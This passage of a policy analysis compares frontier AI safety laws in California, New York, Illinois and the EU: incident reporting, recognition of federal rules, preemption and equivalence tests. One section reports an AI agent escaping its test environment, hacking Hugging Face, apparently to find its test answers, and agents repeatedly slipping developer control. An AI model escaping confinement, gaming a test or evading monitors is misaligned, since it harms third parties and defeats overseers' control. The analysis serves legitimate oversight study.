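The Accord has a better claim to be federal guidance, because the president signed it and its subject is similar to that of the state laws. It covers cyber, biological and chemical risks and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. But none of its four commitments is to report incidents to a government. The internal team and the auditor report to the company's board committee. The Accord therefore does not qualify in any of the three states, because each state's clause requires equivalent standards for incident reporting.

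The Accord comes closest to meeting the Illinois test on audits, which California and New York do not require, but it probably fails there too. Illinois expects the auditor to examine incident reporting as well as risk assessment. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord neither sets a single testing method nor provides for a government-appointed auditor. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

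Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories plan to meet regularly to agree standards, and that the Accord mentions its measures could become laws or regulations. If a federal agency later published a common text with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, California and New York could designate it even if it remained voluntary. Until then, an Accord promise could bind a company in California if the company wrote it into its frontier AI framework.

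### No recognition of other states or the EU

All three clauses accept only federal documents. New York and Illinois both set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and define an incident in almost the same way, but a report to one state does not satisfy the other's law. Neither state accepts a report to the EU's AI Office in place of its own, and the AI Act has no clause accepting a report to an American state.

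This limits what the clauses can do for the San Francisco developer, which has to report a loss of control to five authorities in 2027. Suppose that Congress created a 72-hour reporting duty without audits, and that California and New York designated it. The developer would no longer report to California, but it would report to a federal agency, send New York a copy, and still report to two authorities in Illinois and one in Brussels. The total would still be five, compared with six without the clauses. If the federal rule also satisfied Illinois, the number would fall to three.

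The state legislatures could have replaced "federal" with "federal, state or foreign" and kept the equivalence test. One-way recognition does not require the other government to have higher authority, as the driving licence example shows. The clauses make more sense as preparation for a federal law than as a general answer to overlapping rules.

States could also share the reports they receive. New York's office may send incident reports to "other governmental entities", wording broad enough to include agencies in California and Illinois. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulation as a secure channel. This would help the authorities more than the developer, who would still have to report to California even if New York had sent California a copy. Reciprocal arrangements,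 in which governments accept each other's work, would need commitments from both sides.

### Federal proposals to override state laws

Preemption removes the overlap by removing the state rule, and only federal law can do this. An executive order of December 2025 authorised federal lawsuits against states over AI laws that the administration considers harmful to innovation, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the order does not itself preempt anything, and that a challenge would need further agency action or a court case. Companies therefore cannot cite the order to justify ignoring SB 53.

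The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June that the administration's push had stalled in the courts. Even if the push succeeded, a state that lost money would keep its law unless its legislature repealed it.

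In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws and create no new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the document as proposed, so it has no effect on state laws.

Members of Congress have proposed both broad and narrow preemption of state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act that would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). It left states free to regulate models at or after deployment, and it preserved laws that apply to everyone, such as consumer protection. The line between development and deployment would have been hard to apply to SB 53, whose framework covers both.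 Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senator Marsha Blackburn's narrower draft of March 2026 would displace state law only where it conflicts with the federal act (Mondaq, *Congress Takes Aim At AI*).

The June draft would have come close to meeting Illinois's conditions. It used nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as the state laws, required large developers to publish safety plans, and provided for licensed auditors to check compliance every six months, twice as often as under Illinois law. But if the draft had preempted the state duties, Illinois's recognition clause would have had no use, because there would have been no state duties left to satisfy by complying with the federal rule.

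Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions separately in July as the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would require frontier developers to write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The duties on developers would make the bill a serious candidate for acceptance in all three states, depending on its deadlines and the scope of the reviews.

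By December the three leading proposals were a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would be less likely than the July version to satisfy Illinois. The MONITOR Act would require federal approval before an advanced model is released, but approval alone would not qualify in any of the three states because their clauses all require incident reporting.

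### Whether the clauses protect state laws from preemption

Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Where a statute does not mention preemption, courts can still find it implied when nobody could obey both laws, when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or when Congress has regulated a field so fully that it has left no room for the states.

Morrison Foerster argues that the clauses are a "safety valve" that makes implied preemption less likely, because a developer could satisfy the state by satisfying the federal government. This is persuasive where the federal rule is as strict as the state's, since the developer would have only one standard to meet and would struggle to argue that the state law interfered with the federal one. But its case would be weak even without the clause, because it could comply with two reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter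 one.

The harder cases involve a federal rule that is deliberately lighter. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 car without an airbag sued the manufacturer under local law. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices, and the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a local duty to install airbags would obstruct that choice. If a federal agency similarly chose a 15-day deadline to give developers time to investigate, New York's 72-hour deadline would be open to the same objection. The state would most need to designate the federal rule in this situation, but it could not readily designate one so lax.

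The clauses could themselves create a problem, because they let a state punish a breach of a federal standard. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime not to comply with federal rules on registering foreign nationals. The Court held that Congress had occupied that field, so even state rules that complemented the federal ones were invalid. A frontier developer could argue that California's attorney general may not decide when to penalise breaches of a federal AI rule.

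California would have good answers, because Congress has not occupied the field of frontier AI and the developer chose to rely on the federal rule. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court also held that a federal statute on medical devices did not prevent a state from providing damages for breaches of state duties that paralleled federal ones. These answers would be weaker if Congress gave one agency exclusive power to enforce federal AI rules.

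A court would probably give more weight to a clause that a state had used than to one it had left unused. If California refused for years to designate an equivalent federal rule, a developer could argue that the promised relief was not available in practice. Illinois has a duty to designate such a rule, but its audit condition makes that duty less likely to arise.

The clauses cannot stop Congress from expressly preempting state laws, though they may influence whether it chooses to. Morrison Foerster suggests that they could inform the debate over including an express preemption provision. Before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, MultiState (2025) made the related argument that similar laws in two large states could better withstand federal preemption challenges. Federal law is supreme however many states agree, but agreement weakens the political complaint about a patchwork of state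 rules. The states' remaining differences still support that complaint. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes New York's version as "another unique state standard", citing its 72-hour deadline.

A federal statute like those proposed in December, which would expressly preserve stronger state laws, would protect those laws more than the recognition clauses do. Even that protection might be incomplete, because the federal statute in *Geier* preserved liability under local law and the Court still found a conflict. Developers would also still face duplicate requirements, which would give them a practical reason to ask California, New York and Illinois to use their recognition clauses.

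## When two sets of rules are equivalent

The clauses in which California, New York and Illinois accept federal rules depend on whether those rules are substantially equivalent to the state's own, meaning close enough to take their place. None of the three statutes defines substantial equivalence. Two laws can be equivalent because they have the same text, impose the same duties, or protect people equally well in practice. Laws that match in one of these ways often differ in another, so two officials can disagree about equivalence even when they agree on the facts.

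### Text, duties and protection

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost identical words, but a developer has 15 days to report one in California and 72 hours in the other two states.

Small changes of wording are harder to judge. New York and California require safety frameworks to cover the same ten topics, but a New York framework must describe how the company "handles" them, while a Californian one must describe how it "approaches" them. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thinks this change may make no practical difference. But the final New York text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also requires the description to be "in detail". That phrase could matter more, because New York's attorney general could use it to argue against a vague framework that would pass in California.

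Rules with different wording can impose much the same duty. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice borrows no wording from California's law, but its signatories must also write a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date.

Identical duties can protect people unequally, because protection also depends on whether companies comply and whether anyone checks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 AI companies signed the same safety commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a tracker that later graded Anthropic B− for keeping them and the other leading developers C or worse. Different duties can also provide similar protection. If New York passed on every incident report the day it arrived, California would hear of most incidents within 72 hours, although its own law allows companies 15 days to report.

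The recognition clauses in California and New York compare "standards or requirements", which means duties. The Illinois clause also compares how a federal document deals with catastrophic risk. None of the three includes a test of how well the federal rule works.

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized" and says that together they set a de facto national standard. This is a fair description of the definitions and the contents of the framework, but not of the deadlines or audits.

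### The four regimes side by side

The table compares the rules for large developers. The EU column combines the AI Act with the Code's safety chapter, whose text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
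| Risks covered | Mass-casualty weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human supervision, loss of control | Same as California | Same as California |
| Harm that makes an incident reportable | One death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach | Death or injury from weight theft or loss of control; more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a covered risk; no harm needed for some deception of the developer | Same as California | Same as California |
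| Ordinary reporting deadline | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger to life | None separate | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside checks | Code: independent evaluation of models, with exceptions | Developer discloses whether it used outside evaluators | Same as California | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

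The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A signatory has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills (including California's vetoed SB 1047), the Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that all nine call for developers to write a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, and publish the framework in some form. They differ on which companies, models, risks and harms to cover. The EU covers more of each than any current state law.

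In May 2026 the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations caught about six times as many models as the American states' threshold of 10^26, going by figures from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training computation. CSIS reports that Epoch AI was then tracking three models above 10^26 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected it to bind only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold. Raising it could bring the EU closer to the American states without any state changing its law.

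CSIS attributes the agreement partly to the people involved. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the Code's working groups. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of another and helped write the report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. This convincingly explains why the texts look alike. It also means that nine similar frameworks are weak evidence that the measures work, because their drafters did not reach the same answer independently. CSIS describes the shared measures as a "minimum common denominator".

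Comparisons between jurisdictions can get important details wrong. CSIS groups Illinois with California under a 15-day deadline, but the text published by the Illinois General Assembly sets 72 hours. An official who relied on the CSIS summary would conclude that the two deadlines are equivalent, when California's is five times as long.

CSIS also groups outside evaluation and the Illinois audit together, though they check different things. Evaluators under the Code test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. An Illinois auditor will examine whether the company met its legal duties, including following its own framework. A company could pass the audit with a dangerous model, so neither check replaces the other.

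### Stolen weights and no injuries

Suppose thieves copy the weights of the San Francisco developer's most capable model in March 2027, and nobody is hurt. Many safety researchers consider such a theft one of the most serious things that can happen to a developer, because whoever holds the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

The developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident in any of the three states. In the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), unauthorised access to weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and New York and Illinois use the same words. The weights might be worth more than $1 billion, and all three laws count intangible property, but damage on that scale counts only if it arises from a model doing something on the statutory list, such as carrying out a cyberattack or evading its developer's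 control. In a burglary by humans, the model does none of these things. If the model had copied itself out, the developer would find it harder to justify not reporting, though it could argue that it had lost no property because it still had its own copy.

A signatory of the EU Code would have five days to report the incident to the AI Office. The Code lists the removal of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, whether the model itself or an unauthorised person removes them, and does not require that anyone be injured. The developer would then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

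A developer that had not signed the Code could argue that it need not report a cybersecurity breach in Europe either. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3, includes serious harm to property but does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own terms, so even a signatory might dispute the five-day rule, despite having committed to it.

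The three state laws are equivalent here in text, in duties and in protection, because none of them requires a report. Equivalent laws can therefore share the same gap. Officials can do most with a warning before anyone misuses the weights, but the injury condition delays the duty to report until someone has been hurt. If the thieves used the model to hurt a person in June, the 72 hours in New York and Illinois would start only when the developer learned enough to connect the injury with the theft. Legislators may have accepted this delay because they expected developers to call the police anyway, and because a report describing a security failure would itself be valuable to thieves.

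New York could close the gap without new legislation. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's new AI office can write rules "as needed", a broad power that California did not give its own agency. The New York State Senate's text lets the office consider additional reporting requirements, which could cover the theft of model weights. A developer relying on a federal rule would probably still have to file such a report, because the recognition clause covers only the statute's own duty to report incidents.

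### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an AI agent running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions between 9 and 13 July. They concluded that it had apparently been looking for the answers to its test. The only customer content it reached was five datasets, and nobody has reported an injury.

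Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said publicly that its system had acted on its own in what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" (ABC7 Los Angeles, *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*, 2026). In August, OpenAI added that several models had taken part, mainly an internal research model with reduced safeguards.

California's SB 53 had been in force since January. It covers unreleased models, and OpenAI is a large frontier developer, so the law applied if at least one of the models involved had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. The incident caused no injury and far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out every kind of critical safety incident except deception. To qualify as deception, a model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed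 to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Two of these conditions look easy to meet. The agent was taking a test of hacking ability, but OpenAI did not design the test to find out whether the agent would escape, and an unaided attack on another company is good evidence of increased risk. Deception is harder to establish because an agent can break out of an enclosure without misleading anyone. If the agent hid its activity from OpenAI's monitors, OpenAI had to tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, so by 5 August at the latest, counting from its public statement. If the agent escaped without deceiving anyone, SB 53 probably required no report.

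In the EU, the duty to report serious incidents had applied since August 2025. OpenAI signed the Code, which lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, so under the Code it had to tell the AI Office by 26 July at the latest. OpenAI could argue that the Act regulates models on the EU market, and that an internal research model had never been there. That argument is weaker if the agent also used released models or versions of them with fewer safeguards, because the Code treats such versions as part of the same model. The AI Office could not fine anyone until 2 August, and no court has considered whether it can punish a failure to report that began before that date and continued after it.

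Neither New York nor Illinois required a report, because their reporting duties start on 1 January 2027. If a similar intrusion happened after that date, the developer would have 72 hours to answer the same question about deception.

The shorter deadline also starts differently. California counts from "discovering" an incident, whereas New York and Illinois count from when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May. Under the New York wording, a company that noticed such activity in May and had good reason to believe that a critical safety incident had occurred could not wait for an investigation to finish in July. If the evidence was in logs that nobody had read,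 the period would not have started, because the company would not yet have learned the facts.

Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI reported the intrusion to California or the AI Office. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the state's yearly summary will be anonymous. In November the Commission asked OpenAI for the number and effects of its incidents, which suggests that it still lacked a full account, but OpenAI may have filed a report in July.

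None of the four laws requires a developer to tell the victim. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had to ask OpenAI publicly for complete records of the agent's activity (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report after its review.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and it mentions no claim under SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, after publicly reporting 27 incidents. No court has tested these allegations, and the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants,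 penalties of $2,500 per violation would total $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single unreported critical safety incident. Courts can count violations in other ways, and the injunction Bonta wants may matter more to OpenAI than the money.

The suit suggests that SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. A developer could lose control of its agents 80 times without a reportable incident if nobody was hurt and no agent deceived it in the statutory sense. The state might still learn of such events from the regular summaries of internal-use risk, but those have no 15-day deadline.

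### Data adequacy and the *Schrems* judgments

Since the 1990s, the EU has assessed whether other countries' data protection laws are equivalent to its own, and courts have twice overturned its findings on the United States. Companies may freely send personal data to a country outside the EU if the European Commission has decided that the country protects it adequately. In 2000 the Commission accepted Safe Harbour, a scheme in which American companies certified that they followed a list of privacy principles.

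After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, asked the Irish data regulator to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which declared the Commission's Safe Harbour decision invalid in *Schrems I* (2015). The Court read "adequate" protection to mean protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. The other country may use different means, but they must be effective in practice. The Commission had examined the Safe Harbour privacy principles but had made no finding about limits on the US agencies that could override those principles.

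In 2016 the Commission adopted a replacement, Privacy Shield, which added written assurances about surveillance and an ombudsperson in the US State Department to hear complaints from Europeans. In *Schrems II* (2020) the Court struck that down too, because the surveillance programmes went further than strictly necessary and the ombudsperson could not bind the intelligence agencies. The ruling took effect at once, although more than 5,000 companies had joined the scheme. Many switched to standard contract terms, which the Court still allowed if they gave enough protection. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transfers that relied on such terms.

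The third attempt has so far survived in court. In 2022, President Biden issued an order that limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and created a review court for complaints. The Commission then adopted the EU–US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it. The court dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed. The judges assessed the decision on the facts of July 2023, so they did not consider the removal in January 2025 of most members of a US privacy oversight board that the Commission had relied on. The Commission is responsible for monitoring such changes, and for suspending or repealing its decision if protection falls too far.

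American officials have long complained that the test is unfair. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Court held American surveillance to a standard that it could not fully apply to French or German intelligence agencies. The complaint has some merit as a matter of fairness between governments, but it does not help the people the test exists to protect, whose data companies send abroad.

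In 2019 the Commission accepted Japan's data protection law as equivalent after the Japanese regulator adopted supplementary rules that bind Japanese companies when they handle data from the EU. An equivalence decision can therefore rest on the other country's law plus a short list of extra duties, which suits frontier AI laws that are similar but not identical.

### Substituted compliance in derivatives regulation

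American financial regulators use a less demanding test. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) authority over most swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. That authority covers activities abroad that have a direct and significant connection with US commerce. A French bank that dealt swaps with American clients could therefore have duties under both American and European law for the same business, like the San Francisco developer.

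In 2013 the CFTC adopted guidance on substituted compliance, under which a foreign dealer can satisfy certain American rules by following its home country's rules. The home rules must be "comparable to and as comprehensive as" the American ones, but need not be identical. The CFTC compares them category by category, such as risk management or record-keeping, and considers their aims and the home regulator's power to supervise and enforce them. By the end of 2013 it had issued decisions on Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland.

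The dealer stays registered with the CFTC, which can still examine it and sue it. This is the main difference from data adequacy, where the EU has little direct power over the foreign agencies that might misuse the data. It also limits the harm from a mistaken finding of equivalence, since the CFTC can act against a particular dealer without withdrawing its acceptance of the whole country's rules. Because the CFTC compares rules by category, a gap in one area doesn't rule out equivalence in the others.

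The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates swaps based on single securities, also requires a cooperation agreement with the foreign regulator. It can attach conditions to its acceptance of the foreign rules, and can withdraw that acceptance after giving notice and inviting comments.

European regulators faced the same problem when they assessed American clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and collect collateral in case one of them fails. EU rules looked stricter because they required enough collateral to cover two days of price movements, while American rules required enough for one. But American clearing houses calculated collateral on each customer's position separately, whereas the European method let different customers' opposite positions cancel out, so the American method could require more collateral. The two sides agreed on a common approach in February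 2016, after about three years of negotiation.

An equivalence decision can also end for political reasons, even when neither side's law has changed. In 2019 the Commission let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse because talks on a wider agreement with Switzerland had stalled. Switzerland responded by barring EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares, and the trading moved back to Zurich.

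### Applying the test to frontier AI

The Code's reporting rules show how hard it would be to compare frontier AI rules. If Congress enacted them word for word, California's Office of Emergency Services would have to decide whether they were substantially equivalent to SB 53's or stricter. They are stricter on stolen weights, on a single death caused by a chatbot's medical advice, and on most deadlines. They are less strict on imminent danger, for which they set no 24-hour deadline, and on deception, because none of the Code's four deadlines would cover a model that misled its developer without causing harm.

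SB 53 leaves open whether strengths in one area can make up for gaps in another. "Substantially" suggests small gaps are acceptable, but the gap on deception is not small, since deception is the only kind of critical safety incident in the state definition that requires no harm. The CFTC's method would let California accept the federal rule for deaths and stolen weights and keep its own rule for deception. The clause does not expressly allow partial acceptance, so the Office would probably have to accept or reject the document as a whole.

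Officials would do better to work a set of past and invented incidents through both sets of rules, and record who would hear about each one and when, than to compare the texts alone. The state clauses allow officials to decide from the texts, but that is how the Commission went wrong with Safe Harbour. Working through incidents takes little effort and would have exposed the gap on stolen weights before any state copied California's definition. Evidence of how the rules work in practice will take longer to collect. New York's first public summary of incidents is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

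Who can challenge the decision also matters. One student's challenges forced the EU to reconsider twice. In California, any interested person can ask a court to declare a regulation invalid, so a safety group could contest a designation there. Illinois designates documents on a website, which may make it less clear what a challenger should contest.

A revocation could leave developers as exposed as the companies that relied on Privacy Shield, because none of the three state clauses provides a transition period. California and New York could announce a future date when they revoke a designation, giving a developer time to move its reporting back to the state's own rules. They could also give designations an expiry date, as the Commission did in its 2021 adequacy decisions on the United Kingdom, which were to expire after four years unless the Commission extended them. An expiry date would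 make the agency review the federal rule again even if nobody had complained.

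## Mutual recognition of approvals, audits and tests

In mutual recognition, jurisdictions promise to accept each other's rules, approvals, audits or test results, whereas California promises to accept certain federal rules without requiring anything in return. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) describes mutual recognition as an agreed transfer of authority from the host country, where the customers are, to the home country, where the producer is. *Mutual Recognition in International Finance* (Verdier, 2011) notes that each regulator can accept the other's regulation, its supervision or both. A regulator may trust a foreign laboratory to measure something correctly and still disagree with the foreign legislature about how much of it is safe.

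| What the host country accepts | Whose rules apply | Who checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The home country's rules | Home country's | Home country | French liqueur on sale in Germany |
| An approval | Home country's, above a shared minimum | Home country | Airworthiness certificates for aircraft |
| The home country's checking bodies | Host country's | A laboratory in the home country | Radio equipment tested in America for sale in Europe |
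| Inspection or test results | Host country's, or rules it considers equivalent | Home country gathers the evidence, host country decides | Inspections of medicine factories |

Under the first row, the EU would accept the San Francisco developer's compliance with SB 53 as sufficient. Under the last row, the AI Office would read an American laboratory's test results but make its own decision under the AI Act.

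### Cassis de Dijon

The EU's version of the first kind grew out of a dispute about blackcurrant liqueur. In 1976 Rewe, a German cooperative, wanted to import Cassis de Dijon, which is 15–20% alcohol. German law required at least 25% for fruit liqueurs, so the spirits authority told Rewe that it could not sell the drink in Germany. The European Court of Justice saw no valid reason to keep out a drink lawfully produced and marketed in another member state (*Judgment of the Court of Justice, Rewe-Zentral, Case 120/78*, 1979).

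The ruling still lets a state enforce its own rule against imports if the rule is necessary for effective tax supervision, public health, fair trading or consumer protection. Germany argued that weak drinks build up a tolerance to alcohol, and that weaker liqueurs had an unfair price advantage because of the high tax on alcohol. The judges replied that German shops already sold many weak drinks, that people often diluted strong ones, and that a label stating the strength would inform buyers well enough. The ruling also applies only where the EU has no common rules, so it does little for frontier models inside the EU, where the AI Act sets them.

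Mutual recognition of national rules became a foundation of the EU's single market in goods, though national authorities kept finding reasons to refuse products. A 2019 regulation now requires them to justify each refusal. Recognition was harder to extend to services. In 2004 the Commission proposed letting service companies work across the EU under their home country's rules. Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe opposition from across the political spectrum, and legislators dropped this home-country principle from the final directive in 2006.

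The Court's answer about labels would not carry over to catastrophic risk. Someone who buys a weak liqueur can read the label and bears the consequences, but the victims of a model that helps someone develop a pathogen may never have used it. A host government would therefore have a much stronger case for enforcing its own rule.

No court could impose mutual recognition between California and the EU, and American courts have not imposed it between the states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, wherever the farm was. New York can likewise enforce a shorter reporting deadline than California's.

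### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

In May 1998 the EU and the United States signed an agreement covering six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, medicine factories and medical devices. The two sides agreed to accept each other's checking, but Article 4 of the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* rules out any general acceptance of each other's standards. An American laboratory could certify that a product met European requirements, and a European laboratory could do the same for American requirements. Exporters could therefore use a laboratory at home, but they still had to satisfy both sets of rules.

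The agreement contained many safeguards. Each government had to audit its own laboratories regularly and give the other side at least 60 days' notice of changes to its rules. Either side could challenge a laboratory, which would lose its status if the joint committees could not settle the matter within about 20 days. A regulator could pull a dangerous product from the market at once but had to explain why within 15 days. Either side could leave the agreement with six months' notice.

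The telecommunications and electromagnetic parts work. According to NIST's *U.S.-EU MRA and the U.S.–EEA EFTA States Mutual Recognition Agreements*, a qualified American laboratory can apply to become a "notified body", an organisation the EU authorises to assess products. European laboratories can seek the matching status from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The industry had wanted this. Nicolaidis and Shaffer add that the FCC used to certify all new equipment itself but began letting private laboratories do so in 1998.

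The electrical safety part failed because of a dispute over who would inspect the laboratories. Under the agreed procedure, European authorities would inspect their own laboratories and send a full application to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, which could accept or reject it. The European Commission (2003) reported that OSHA refused to follow the procedure and insisted that only it could carry out the inspections. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003* (2003) then suspended the EU's own obligations and asked for a progress report within three years, but the two sides never resolved the dispute. In December 2010 OSHA also turned down a European request to accept manufacturers' own declarations of safety, as Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU’s electrical safety system* reported.

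OSHA's caution is only part of the explanation. American manufacturers could already sell electrical goods in Europe without an outside certificate, and laboratories that OSHA had approved would have faced more competition with no benefit in return. Nicolaidis and Shaffer found no American group pressing for this part of the agreement.

The part of the EU-US mutual recognition agreement that covers medicine factories "was never fully implemented", according to the EU's medicines agency, EMA (2026). The two sides rewrote it in 2017. That November, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the inspectorates of eight member states, which EMA called unprecedented, and continued to assess the others one by one. It had accepted all 28 by July 2019, according to an announcement by Belgium's medicines regulator, FAMHP, *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers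 inspections* (2019). Pharmaceutical Technology Europe, a trade magazine, attributes the delay of about 20 years mainly to the time the two sides needed to trust each other.

The medical devices part covered only lower-risk products, such as bandages. The FDA and its partners were still issuing progress reports on how to implement it at the end of 2002, and it appears never to have become fully operational.

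According to Nicolaidis and Shaffer, the European Commission concluded in 2004 that recognising foreign certificates without aligning the underlying rules had proved unattainable. Laboratories had to learn two sets of rules, and companies still paid for two rounds of testing. The Commission's conclusion fits most of the other sectors, but not telecommunications.

### Aircraft certificates and the Boeing 737 MAX

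Aviation has the widest system of recognised approvals. Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention requires each country to accept the airworthiness certificate issued by an aircraft's country of registration, provided that the requirements behind it meet the Convention's minimum standards. Regulators approve new designs separately, through bilateral agreements under which one regulator usually accepts most of the other's work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted the Boeing 737 MAX in this way after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved it in 2017.

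The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of a 1960s aircraft, with added software that could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. EASA relied on the FAA, which had Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. A panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions later found that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of how the software worked.

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and EASA followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it had no basis for grounding the MAX, then did so on 13 March. Foreign regulators had rarely overruled the FAA on an American aircraft, and EASA did not go back to deferring to it as before. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, but EASA waited until January 2021, after its own review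 and test flights.

Countries continued to accept American certificates for other aircraft after they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. The Chicago Convention allows a country to restrict flights over its territory immediately in the interest of public safety. These restrictions prevented further deaths, but countries imposed them only after 346 people had died.

### A common minimum, continuing oversight and a way out

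Nicolaidis and Shaffer argue that mutual recognition lasts only if governments manage it. The rules must be compatible enough from the start, regulators must keep checking each other's work, and each side must be able to withdraw. Governments can make up for weakness in one area by being stricter in another, for example by starting with low-risk products. The text of the electrical safety deal included all three conditions, but the deal still failed, so the regulators who have to carry out an arrangement must also want it.

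Frontier AI laws share a minimum documentation requirement, the safety framework, but the states have no common minimum standard for safety itself. If New York accepted a framework because California's law covered it, New York would be relying on a company's promises. A shared minimum could instead specify which dangerous abilities a developer must test for, who may run the tests and what records they must keep.

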